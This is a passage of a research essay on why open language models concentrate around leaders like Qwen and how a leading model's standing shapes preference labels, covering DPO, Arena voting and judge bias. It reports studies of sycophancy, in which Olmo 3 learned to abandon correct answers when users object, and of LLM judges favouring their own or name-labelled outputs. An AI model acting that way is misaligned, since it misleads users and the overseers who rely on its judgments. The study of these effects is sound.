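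The models with fitness and aging give a simpler explanation. Popularity may help a language model, but language models age quickly and new ones are often much better, so the advantage rarely lasts. If so, the weaker form of the first claim could be true, but the stronger form, a steadily rising share, would hold only for limited periods.

### Other reasons to choose Qwen

Apart from popularity, the most obvious explanation for a model's success is its quality. On Arena, where people compare answers without seeing which model wrote them, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024. Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads about eight months later. Lambert and Brand argue that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because developers tend to pick whichever model is best. Van de Rijt and colleagues made the same point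 about success in general.

But quality cannot be the whole explanation. DeepSeek-V3 put China ahead on Arena, yet far more developers built on Qwen. Size may explain the difference. DeepSeek-V3 is too large for most people to run, let alone train further, while Alibaba offers Qwen in sizes from under a billion weights to hundreds of billions. In Lambert and Brand's data, DeepSeek has 47% of downloads among models with more than 250 billion weights, and Qwen has 44% among those with fewer than 10 billion, which account for about three quarters of all downloads.

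Small models also have an artificial advantage in download counts, because programmers use them in automated tests. Lambert and Brand estimate that a model with 1.5 billion weights routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. In February 2026 six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as everything released by six other companies, including OpenAI and NVIDIA. A developer that publishes many small models will therefore rank near the top in downloads, whatever its reputation.

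Licenses may matter too. According to The AI Wire, the August report attributes Qwen's lead among derivatives to regular releases, a wide range of sizes and the Apache 2.0 license, which lets companies use and change a model with few conditions. Llama's license is more restrictive, and Meta requires people to accept its terms before downloading the weights. Good documentation could have a similar effect. These advantages would attract developers even if they didn't know how many others used the model.

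Popularity can also make a model more useful, as in Arthur's account of lock-in. Rai describes a self-reinforcing ecosystem in which more developers adopt Qwen, build more derivatives and so attract more users. Converted copies might contribute to this. The August report counted 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a format that lets people run them on ordinary computers. Alibaba's Qwen team had published only 54 of them, and volunteers made the rest. If volunteers convert the most popular models first, those models become easier to run and more people will use them. Success would then compound even if nobody chose a model for its reputation. But the total doesn't show whether the users or the conversions came first.

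### How far anyone has shown preferential attachment

Some researchers have looked more directly for preferential attachment among open models. In *Ecosystem of Large Language Models for Code* (2024), Yang, Shi and colleagues found that the popularity of programming models and datasets on Hugging Face followed a power law. They took this as a sign that users prefer widely recognized models, but as with networks in general, a power law alone does not show that.

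In *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on Hugging Face*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) used a formula for scientific citations to describe how many fine-tuned versions a model accumulates over time. For each model, they estimated how soon interest peaks, how long it lasts and the model's fitness relative to others. The formula matched most models' growth well. But it assumes that existing versions attract new ones, which is called preferential attachment, so a good match does not show that they do. Testing this would require comparing the formula with one that has the same fitness and aging but no preferential attachment, to see which better predicts later growth.

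Comparing releases from one developer gives a rough idea of how much the developer's name helps its models. Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age, so a score above 1 means an unusually strong start. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, stayed below 1 for as long as they followed it, while the company's GLM-5 scored about 20 after a month. DeepSeek-V3.2 also stayed below 1, although DeepSeek was one of the best-known names in the field, so a developer's reputation evidently doesn't guarantee success. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 19 within a week, before many people could have tested it thoroughly. OpenAI's fame may have helped, but the score can't separate its effect from that of advance publicity or early benchmark results.

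The records therefore show that use is concentrated and that leaders can lose their position within a year or two, but they do not establish that popularity itself attracts developers, which the first claim requires. The evidence against the claim is no stronger, since larger differences in quality and size could easily hide a modest advantage from popularity.

An experiment could settle much of this. Models are better suited to such an experiment than songs or petitions, because researchers could upload identical weights under two unfamiliar names and know that the copies were equal in quality. They could then give one copy a head start in downloads and likes and see which one developers choose. Hugging Face could also vary the order in which it lists similar models for different visitors, as Music Lab did between its two experiments. That would separate the effect of a visible download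 count from the effect of appearing at the top of the page.

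## How a model's standing becomes a preference label

A leading model's standing can affect preference labels in at least four ways. A developer can automatically prefer the answer from the larger or higher-ranked model, use a leading model as the judge, collect votes on a public site, or show the judge which model wrote each answer. The swap test, which exchanges the models' identities but keeps the answers the same, gives different results for these methods.

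| What decides the label | Does the label depend on standing? | Where standing comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Size or rank of the model that wrote the answer | Entirely | The rule itself |
| A leading model's scores for unsigned answers | In part | The choice of judge |
| People's votes on unsigned answers | No | Only in how often each model appears |
| A judge that sees the models' names | In part | Whatever the judge associates with each name |

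### Size or rank as the label

Geng and colleagues call their method delta learning, after the difference, or delta, in quality between the chosen and rejected answers. They started from the preference data for Tülu 3, for which the Allen Institute had collected answers to 271,000 prompts from strong models, some with about 70 billion weights. GPT-4o had scored those answers, and the highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the chosen one. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but had Qwen 2.5 3B write every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B write every rejected one, with no judge reading either.

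Training on these pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training the same model on the official Tülu 3 data raised it to 63.0. The model trained on these pairs also outscored the smaller model that wrote the chosen answers, which averaged 57.5.

Geng and colleagues explain how this can happen using a much simpler learner, a classifier defined by a single direction. Its accuracy depends on the angle between its direction and the correct one. The cosine of that angle is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Suppose a student has a cosine of 0.6 and its two teachers have cosines of 0.3 and 0.1. Imitating either teacher would make the student worse. Preference training instead pushes the student along the stronger teacher's direction minus the weaker teacher's, and this difference has a component of 0.3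 − 0.1 = 0.2 along the correct direction.

The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors. When there are many dimensions, these errors rarely align with the student's, so the student usually improves if training stops early enough. The result might not hold for a student that had already learned from the same leading model, because the two would share some errors and preferring the leader's answers could reinforce them. This risk follows from the mathematics, but Geng and colleagues did not measure it in language models.

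Geng and colleagues measured how large the gap between the two models needs to be. They paired seven Qwen 2.5 models in all 21 possible ways and had GPT-4o rate a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the rating gap widened to about 0.55 points, then leveled off. The 8B model being trained got worse with two of the pairings, in which the 72B model's answers were preferred to those of the 32B or the 14B model. They suspect that both answers in these pairs were much better than anything the 8B model could write, and that training made it less likely to produce either.

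Once the chosen answers were about as good as the trained model's own, better ones added little. A developer may therefore gain little from having the best model write the chosen answers. Several ordinary models from different families might work as well, which would spread the influence across those families.

Ettinger and colleagues used the size rule for Olmo 3, with a much wider gap between model sizes. They had already taught their reasoning model by imitation, and further imitation of Qwen3-32B's answers made it worse. Pairing those same answers with much weaker ones from Qwen3-0.6B made them useful for training again. A leading model's answers can therefore keep influencing another model after imitation has stopped helping.

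The size rule also rewards traits that have little to do with quality. Larger models tend to write longer answers, and in a fifth of the size-labeled pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. To keep the model from becoming wordy, the team limited the difference to 100 tokens in ordinary chat and multi-turn conversations. Length is easy to measure, but a preference for a certain tone or way of organizing an argument would be harder to find and remove.

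Some developers have automatically labeled a closed model's answer as the preferred one. In late 2023, Intel released about 12,000 pairs in which OpenAI's GPT models wrote the chosen answers and Meta's open Llama 2 wrote the rejected ones. In some of Olmo 3's multi-turn pairs, GPT-4o wrote the chosen reply and GPT-3.5 the rejected one. All of these labels fail the swap test completely.

### A leading model as the judge

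Most developers who want labels based on the answers themselves, but can't afford human judges, use a strong model as the judge. The best-known dataset of this kind is *UltraFeedback* (2023). Several models from a larger pool answer each prompt, and GPT-4 scores four answers. For the detailed ratings, GPT-4 is given all four together, which may help it apply the same standard to each. Developers commonly turn the scores into pairs by labeling the highest-rated answer as chosen and a random lower-rated one as rejected (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The Tülu 3 data came from a later version of this method.

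Developers used GPT-4 as the judge because it was the leading model at the time. If another company's model had been ahead, they would probably have used that one, and some of the pairs on which the two judges disagreed would have received the opposite label. The labels therefore depend partly on the judge's reputation, though not on the names of the models that wrote the answers, which were hidden. Measuring how much the judge's reputation affects the labels would require a second judge to score the same answers.

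A model's standing can also determine which answers reach the judge. In an early experiment, Geng and colleagues removed every answer in UltraFeedback from models whose scores on the public site Arena were close to or above that of Llama 3.2 3B, without changing any labels. They were testing whether weak answers alone could improve a stronger model, and found a small but real improvement.

The Olmo 3 team needed weaker models for a different reason. They first tried to improve on the previous Olmo model's judged pairs by using a newer judge, GPT-4.1, and stronger models to write the answers. This did not improve the results, probably because all the answers were now good, so the chosen ones were barely better than the rejected ones. The team then included answers from weak models for every prompt and used the worst answer as the rejected one.

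| Preference data for an early 7B version of Olmo 3 Instruct | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Judged pairs from the previous Olmo model | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and stronger models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models included and the worst answer rejected | 57.4 |
| Size-labeled pairs only | 57.6 |
| Size-labeled and improved judged pairs together | 60.4 |

The two kinds of pairs gave almost the same average, but they helped with different tasks, so combining them worked best. That gives developers good reason to use both, so size labels might remain common even if judging became free.

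A dataset's name doesn't reliably show where its labels came from. Olmo 3's reasoning data includes 32,778 prompts from UltraFeedback, but Qwen3 models wrote new answers to them, and the size rule, not GPT-4's original judgments, determined the labels.

### When judges favor their own kind

A judge can favor a leading model's answer without knowing which model wrote it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. The human ratings were needed because a strong model's answers may really be better. Models that were better at recognizing their own writing also favored it more, which suggests that familiar style was part of the reason.

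The favoritism extends to models that learned from the judge. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes experiments in which one model writes the training data for a smaller "student" model and a related model then judges the student. Each judge favored its own student. The bias was stronger for smaller students and for some types of question, and especially hard to detect on subjective questions.

These experiments tested judges evaluating finished models, but the same bias would affect preference labels. If GPT-4.1 compared equally good answers from a model that learned from GPT-4.1 and a model that did not, it would pick the first model's answer more often. A model trained on those labels would then learn to prefer GPT-like answers, even if no GPT model had written any of them.

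The swap test would miss this bias because the judge is responding to the text. Detecting it requires comparing the judge's scores with those that unrelated judges or people give the same pairs.

### Votes on public arenas

Public arenas avoid biased model judges by having people vote. Voters on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, choose between two anonymous answers or declare a tie, so their votes pass the swap test. But developers and journalists use Arena's ranking to decide which models are leading, so the ranking can influence labels elsewhere.

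Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and gives each competitor a strength, π. The chance that A beats B is

π_A / (π_A + π_B).

If models A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, A should beat B two times out of three, and B should beat C equally often. A should then beat C four times out of five, even if the two have never been compared directly. Arena finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and shows them on a scale like the one for chess ratings. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of decisive votes.

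A model's score depends on how often it wins and against whom. Appearing more often does not in itself raise the score, but it gives the model a larger share of any dataset developers make from the votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million Arena votes and 243 models, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while no model from Reka, a small company, appeared in more than 3.3%.

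If both models won 60% of their comparisons, then on such days the first would supply the chosen answer in about 20% of all pairs and the second in 2%. Even if every vote were blind and honest, a model trained on them would get ten times as many winning answers from the leader as from the other model. LMArena, which runs Arena, explains in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it deliberately shows the best models more often to make the site better for users. This is a mild form of cumulative advantage, since a high rank brings more appearances, which give the developer more data.

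Much of the apparent disagreement about open models' share of the data comes from different definitions of "open". Singh and colleagues estimate that 41 fully open models received 8.9% of the data and another 83 with downloadable weights received 29.7%. The total, 38.6%, is close to the 40.9% that LMArena gives for all open models. Google and OpenAI together received about 40%.

### Private testing and the disputed boost

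The more serious complaint is about how models get their ranks. Singh and colleagues found that Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only one. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before releasing Llama 4. Because every score includes some luck, the best of many scores is usually too high.

Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting the same 8-billion-weight model twice without telling the site's operators. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models scored between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. LMArena correctly replies that the difference between the identical copies was noise, since their scores were within each other's margins of error, but a company still benefits from that noise if it can choose the higher score.

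How much it benefits is less clear. Singh and colleagues say in one passage that testing 10 versions adds about 100 points in their simulation, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. LMArena objects that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ, and estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A model with an 11-point lead would be expected to win 51.6% of decisive votes.

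A rough calculation supports a modest figure for the gain. The identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points. If a company tested 27 equally good versions with the same margin, the highest-scoring one would be rated about 20 points too high on average. LMArena points out that new votes would then reduce the error. A larger gain would require real differences between the versions, so the company would partly be choosing a model that voters liked better.

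The programmer and blogger Simon Willison criticized an earlier response from LMArena for avoiding the main issue, that companies can hide their unsuccessful attempts. LMArena has since said that any developer may test several versions. If a developer tests more than 10 at once, LMArena plans to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in. Neither side is neutral, since most of the Singh team work at Cohere, which enters its own models, and LMArena is defending its own site.

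Access to Arena data may also help companies adapt their models to its users. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. On 500 prompts taken from Arena, these versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons against Llama 3.1 8B. Their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly. GPT-4o judged the comparisons, so LMArena is right that they do not show how much a model would gain with human voters. But they suggest that models trained on the same popular source will move toward the same kind of answer.

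### How few votes decide first place

The order at the top of a leaderboard can depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In an older Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two was enough. In those two votes, one GPT-4 version lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without them, it moved ahead of another GPT-4 version into first place.

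Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging votes. Removing two at random would almost never have this effect. The result shows the two models were nearly tied. The MT-bench ranking, which used 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, was much more robust. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

A model's rank can also depend on which other models are ranked with it. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues explain in *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) that a Bradley–Terry ranking behaves like a Borda count, a voting method that gives candidates credit for every rival they are ranked above. Adding models that A usually beats and B usually loses to can therefore move A above B, even though neither A nor B has changed.

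Retired models cause a related problem because the prompts on the site change over time. A retired model keeps its results from older prompts, while its rivals continue to get results on new ones. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. Open models were somewhat more likely to have been retired than closed ones. LMArena has promised to mark retired models clearly.

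These weaknesses matter most for labels that depend on small differences in rank. If a developer always preferred answers from the top model on Arena, two votes could determine which model's style other models learned. Two votes wouldn't affect the choice between Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, because the gap between them is so large.

### When the judge can see the names

Most of these methods hide the models' names from the judge. A small, informal experiment in 2026 tested what can happen when the names are visible. Three open models reviewed short Python programs and decided whether to accept each one immediately or test it first. For each program, only the name of the model credited with writing it changed.

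The name of the code's supposed author affected whether models accepted it. When the label named one of Google's Gemma models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b switched from accepting the code to testing it in as many as 34 of 126 cases. In English-language prompts, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B was 19 percentage points more likely to accept code attributed to Claude Opus 4.6 than code with no named author. Part of that increase was a reaction to seeing any name at all, since invented names raised acceptance by about 8 points. With Polish instructions, the Claude name raised acceptance by only 3 points.

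The three reviewers differed in which names they trusted. In English, Qwen trusted its own family least, while gpt-oss was most lenient toward OpenAI's models. If visible names influenced preference labels in the same way, different judges would favor different models, which would not necessarily lead to convergence on one leader. Convergence would be more likely if many developers used the same judge.

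The experiment covered only 63 programs, each in a correct and a faulty version, and its author personally checked 10 of them. The reviewers ran with their reasoning turned off, and they decided whether to test code rather than which of two answers was better. The experiment is good evidence that a name can change a model's judgment, but it gives no estimate of how many preference labels names have changed.

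Hiding model names is an easy precaution, but answers sometimes reveal which model wrote them. Ettinger and colleagues removed chosen answers that mentioned other model developers. This prevents Olmo 3 from learning to introduce itself as Qwen, but it leaves Qwen's writing style in the data.

### Why these labels may be mostly right

The best argument for using standing is that it usually tracks quality. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o judge their pairs, its choices matched the size rule 80.5% of the time. They note that GPT-4's agreement with human annotators is only about 65% by one estimate. Training on GPT-4o's labels for the same answers, which a developer would have to pay for, gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size labels.

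The pairs in that test came from a 3B and a 1.5B model. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B differ far more in size, so the larger model probably writes the better answer even more often. A fair judge would also prefer its answer in most pairs, so blind labels might have trained a very similar model.

The defense has limits. GPT-4o is itself a leading model and shares at least one bias with the size rule, toward long answers, so some of the agreement may reflect shared biases. The benefit may also depend on the model, since *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports very small gains from single-pair data for some small models. Benchmark averages mostly measure whether answers are correct, so they would not show that a model had lost an acceptable but unusual way of answering.

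The two methods also make different kinds of mistakes. A judge can err in favor of either model, so its errors partly cancel out, but the size rule's errors always favor the larger model. Even a small share of these errors can therefore push the trained model consistently toward one model's habits, though how far depends on whether those habits also appear in the rejected answers.

### How much data each method supplies

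Nobody knows how much of the preference data behind current models comes from each method. Lambert writes that even the split between human and AI data in the latest models is unknown. The size rule supplied all the pairs for Olmo 3's reasoning model and about half for its Instruct model. But the Allen Institute is unusual in publishing such details, and its choices may not be typical.

It is also unclear whether popularity alone ever decides a label. The documented recipes base labels on size, capability, a judge's scores or people's votes, not on downloads or likes. Popularity could still affect which models a developer considers, and then a widely used model would supply more of the answers even if every label were fair.

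Developers could make much of this measurable by recording which model wrote each answer in a pair, who judged the pair, and whether the judge could see the models' names. Researchers could then count the labels decided by a model's standing and have people judge a sample of those pairs blind, to see how often the leading model was preferred when its answer wasn't better.

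## What training on a leader's answers does to one model

Preference training changes how likely a model is to give each possible answer. When a leading model wrote most of the chosen answers, the training can turn a slight preference for one kind of answer into near certainty. It can also pass on habits of the leading model that have nothing to do with quality. The mathematics predicts both effects, though real training rarely takes them as far as is theoretically possible.

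### The objective and its solution

RLHF and DPO have the same goal. For each prompt, they look for the answer probabilities P that maximize

average reward − β × D(P, P_ref).

The reward r(y) measures how good an answer y is. P(y) is the trained model's probability of giving that answer, and P_ref(y) is the reference model's. The divergence D is the average of ln(P(y)/P_ref(y)) over the answers the trained model gives. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the trained model favors answers that the reference model rarely gives.

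The best solution has a simple form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took as their starting point:

P(y) = P_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Each answer's original probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β). Dividing by Z, the sum of these products over all answers, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reference model gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and B's reward is higher by 0.2. When β is 1, B's probability rises only to 34%. Lowering β to 0.1 makes the penalty for moving away from the reference model ten times smaller. B's odds against A then grow by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4, and its probability rises to 76%.

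In theory, then, preference training only reweights answers the model could already give. An answer with zero probability keeps it. This isn't much of a limit in practice, because a language model gives almost any text a tiny probability, and the exponential factor can be enormous.

### How DPO learns from pairs

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. If a model is the best solution for some reward, that reward must equal β ln(P(y)/P_ref(y)) plus an amount that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, which Arena also uses, needs only the difference between two rewards, so the unknown amount cancels out. That leaves a loss, a number that training tries to make small, for each pair:

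loss = −ln σ( β ln[P(y_w)/P_ref(y_w)] − β ln[P(y_l)/P_ref(y_l)] ).

Here y_w is the chosen ("winning") answer and y_l is the rejected ("losing") one. Each logarithm measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts the difference into a probability that the chosen answer would win. The loss is large when that probability is low.

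At the start, both logarithms are zero, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the chosen answer's probability and halves the rejected one's. With β at 0.1, the difference is 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.14, which gives a probability of only 53% and a loss of 0.63. This fourfold change in the odds has barely reduced the loss, so training can reduce it much more by changing the odds further.

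Each DPO training step gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. RLHF penalizes the model throughout training for departing from the reference model. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO enforces this penalty only at the final solution, so the model can overfit more easily during training.

### How a 60/40 split becomes 98/2

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model gives each equally often. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what RLHF and DPO would then do. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward is ln(60/40), or 0.405. With β at 0.1, the solution multiplies the odds in A's favor by exp(0.405/0.1), or (60/40)^10, which is about 58. The model therefore gives A 98% of the time.

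The table shows how often the trained model gives the more popular answer, again starting from equal probabilities.

| People's preferences | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 98% | Over 99.99% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 99.9999% | Nearly 100% |

Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so the middle and right-hand columns are realistic. Some recipes use much larger values. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* describes experiments with β at 5 and 10, using a version of DPO that divides each answer's term by its length in tokens. For a 500-token answer, a β of 5 in that version has about the same effect as 0.01 in ordinary DPO.

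The reference model can weaken the effect but usually can't prevent it. If the reference model gives the less popular answer 90% of the time, training on a 60/40 preference with β at 0.1 still raises the popular answer to about 87%.

These figures describe a solution that training may never reach. They also assume that many people judged the same two answers, but in most datasets each pair appears only once, so the model has to generalize from similar pairs. Still, the tendency appears in real models. When Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, it kept using the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship.

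Labels from one judge can remove disagreement before training begins. If people would split 60/40 on a certain kind of pair, a single judge that always sides with the majority labels it 100/0. A rule that prefers the larger model's answer also produces no split labels. Raheja and Pochhi describe DPO as prone to overfitting when preferences are this uniform, because its loss keeps falling as the gap between the answers widens. Identity preference optimization (IPO) instead aims for a fixed gap, so widening the gap past that target no longer lowers the loss.

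### Separating the preference from the penalty

Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the divergence term, which both keeps the model close to the reference model and encourages it to spread its probability over many answers. A developer who lowers β to let the model learn more from the labels also weakens the encouragement to stay varied.

Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives each effect its own weight. A new weight α controls the spread, and β controls only the closeness to the reference model. The solution becomes

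P(y) ∝ P_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α).

When α equals β, this is ordinary DPO. In the 60/40 case, with β still at 0.1, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the popular answer's probability from 98% to 88%. The probability is 69% when α is 0.5 and 60% when α is 1, which equals the share of people who preferred that answer.

Slocum and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-weight Mistral model trained on HH-RLHF. The usual way to get more variety is to raise the temperature, which makes each choice of token more random, but the text soon turns to nonsense. The new method gave a better trade-off than temperature in all nine combinations of a quality measure and a variety measure, and it beat several more refined sampling methods in six.

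Variety also helped with hard problems. On the hardest group of grade-school math questions, a model trained this way solved 10% more than the DPO model when each had 128 attempts, and it needed 84 attempts to match the DPO model's result. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium questions, where trying other methods wastes attempts if the most likely one is usually right.

The team did not recommend setting α to 1, even though that would represent people's preferences in proportion. Quality declined at high values, and intermediate values gave the best results. This may be because some disagreement is error. Raters disagree on 37% of HH-RLHF comparisons, and much of that is probably noise. Amplifying the majority would then correct individual mistakes, as a vote does. But we can't tell from the labels alone whether raters in the minority were mistaken or had different tastes.

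### Does the reward itself favor popular answers?

A different explanation is that the reward is the cause. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simplified learner that picks among a few outcomes and receives a reward for each pick. They showed that training pushes the learner toward an outcome with a strength equal to the outcome's current probability times how far its reward exceeds the average.

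Suppose two equally good answers have a reward of 1 and probabilities of 30% and 20%, and a bad answer has a reward of 0 and a probability of 50%. The average reward is 0.5. Each answer's pull is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which gives 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for the more common good answer and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for the other. The more common answer's lead grows although it is no better. This is cumulative advantage inside a single model, and it is stronger than proportional feedback, so one answer can end up with nearly all the probability.

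Sinha and colleagues correct for this by dividing each answer's reward by how often the answer occurs. In a test with four equally good regions on a grid, a standard method settled on one region, while the corrected method found all four.

The two explanations conflict less than they seem to. Slocum and colleagues describe where training would end up with a given penalty, and Sinha and colleagues describe how the model changes along the way, with the penalty restraining that change. Both predict less variety when the penalty is weak. But the feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe depends on the model learning from its own answers, as in RLHF. A model trained with DPO on a fixed set of a leader's answers doesn't generate new ones during training, so their argument doesn't directly apply.

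### When style gives away the label

Preference pairs can also teach a model preferences that nobody held. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* shows how this happens when the same two models write every pair.

Suppose one model writes the chosen answers and another writes the rejected ones. A surface feature, such as bullet points, appears in a fraction a of the first model's answers and a smaller fraction b of the second's. Someone who can see only whether each answer in a pair has bullet points would guess that the one with them is labeled "chosen", and would flip a coin if both or neither had them.

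The guess is right whenever the chosen answer has bullet points and the rejected one doesn't, which happens with probability a(1 − b) if the models write independently. It is also right in half of the ties. The guesser's accuracy is therefore

a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½ + ½(a − b).

If the leader uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller model in 30%, only the chosen answer has them in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs. In another 38%, both answers or neither have them, and a random guess is right half the time. Guessing the chosen answer from bullet points alone is therefore right in 56% + 19% = 75% of pairs.

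When only one answer in a pair has bullet points, it is the chosen answer 90% of the time (56 out of 62). DPO can amplify this imbalance just as it would amplify a real 90/10 preference for bullet points. The bold-heading experiment by Geng and colleagues, in which headings were the difference that training rewarded, shows how extreme the result can be. In ordinary data, chosen and rejected answers differ in many other ways that could also explain the label, so no single habit is likely to grow that much.

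More data doesn't help, because the 75% depends only on the two models' habits and is the same for a million pairs as for a thousand. Random labeling errors, by contrast, tend to cancel out as a dataset grows.

Averages across a whole dataset can also hide the problem. Suppose the leader uses a certain format 60 percentage points more often than the smaller model in math answers and 60 points less often in chat, so that the overall gap is zero. A model can distinguish math from chat, so it can still use the format to predict the label with 80% accuracy within each kind of prompt.

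### Why several generators help, and when they don't

When different pairs of models write different examples, how well bullet points predict the chosen answer depends on the average gap between how often chosen and rejected answers use them. Suppose three pairs contribute equally, and the chosen answers use bullets 50 percentage points more often than the rejected ones in the first pair, 10 points more often in the second and 30 points less often in the third. The average gap is 10 points, so bullets predict the chosen answer with 55% accuracy, compared with 75% for the first pair alone. If a judge chooses purely on quality, and bullets are unrelated to quality, the average gap is zero and bullets predict the chosen answer no better than chance.

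Both conditions can fail. If better models generally write longer answers, the chosen answers will be longer no matter how many models contribute. Pooling also has little effect if one pair of models writes all the math answers and another pair writes all the chat answers, because each kind of prompt still has a fixed pair.

The rule for labeling answers as chosen or rejected also matters. If a developer collects answers from ten models but always prefers the answer from the higher-ranked model, the top model's answers are still always chosen and the bottom model's always rejected. The model being trained can still use any habit that separates high-ranked models from low-ranked ones to predict which answer is preferred. Collecting answers from more models weakens the influence of one leader's style but may not remove the influence of rank.

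### A habit that the pairs barely show

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that Olmo 3 picked up a leading model's habit of giving in when users object to correct answers, even though almost none of the training data showed that habit. The researchers asked factual questions, objected to the model's correct answers with phrases such as "That's wrong!", and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer. Olmo 3 switched 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards.

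Only 4% of the roughly 260,000 preference examples were conversations with more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in just 11 examples, and none of those showed a model abandoning a right answer. But Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen answers in the size-labeled pairs, abandoned right answers when corrected 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. A model trained on those pairs alone did so 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed.

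The reversal is strong evidence that the labels were responsible, since the prompts and answers stayed the same. According to the researchers, when all the chosen answers come from one model and all the rejected answers come from another, the reward that best fits the labels is the logarithm of how many times more likely the first model is than the second to write a given answer. That reward reflects every difference between the two models, including differences too faint to notice in any one example.

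Across 15 pairs of models from three families, the ratio between the two generators' rates of giving in accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the trained models' rates. Larger models in these families also tended to give in more, so the gap in size may explain some of that relationship. Training a model to imitate the chosen answers raised its rate less than half as much as DPO did, so the contrast with the smaller model's answers was an important part of the cause.

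The pairs that GPT-4.1 judged, whose answers came from 23 open models, had less than half the effect of the full dataset. The judged data for Tülu 3 slightly lowered the rate, and replacing the answers in that data with answers from the two Qwen3 models more than doubled the rate. These results would be expected if mixing answers from many models dilutes the habits of each one.

However, a model can pick up a habit from a leader's answers without losing variety. A model that gives in 32% of the time, up from 12%, has become less reliable but not necessarily more uniform. The habit reduces variety only when it replaces other ways of answering.

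### Mixed results for single pairs

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* tests whether data from a single pair of models also does worse on benchmarks. It takes a judged dataset made for a small model, OLMo2-1B, and keeps the prompts but uses new answers from two models, always preferring the larger model's. OLMo2-1B gained an average of 4.80 points from the original data, but lost an average of 0.14 points when trained on the new answers, across five different pairs of generators.

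Six other models also did better with the original judged data than with pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B. All six improved with the judged data, but three got worse with the Qwen3 pairs.

The single-pair data evidently contained a pattern that was easy to learn. Models trained on it ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one about 27 percentage points more often than models trained on the judged data, but they did worse on benchmarks. Length was one obvious clue, since the chosen answer was longer in about 82% of the Qwen3 pairs, compared with 55% in the original dataset. The Olmo 2 pairs had almost no length difference, but even there, a simple classifier that used only the formatting of math answers ranked a chosen answer above a rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of generators and every time for another.

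A model can get better at ranking answers while its own writing gets much worse. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama 2 model to rank answers about driving, using a method with no reference model. The model picked the best of four unseen answers 99.5% of the time, but almost everything it wrote degenerated into repeating one meaningless token. Of the 17 base models they tried, 14 collapsed similarly. Models trained with standard DPO did not collapse in their tests, so the result does not predict what DPO will do, but it is a reason to distrust ranking accuracy as a measure of success.

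The delta learning team then tried more generators without a judge. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores and always preferred the answer from the higher tier. The table shows the average change in benchmark scores, in points.

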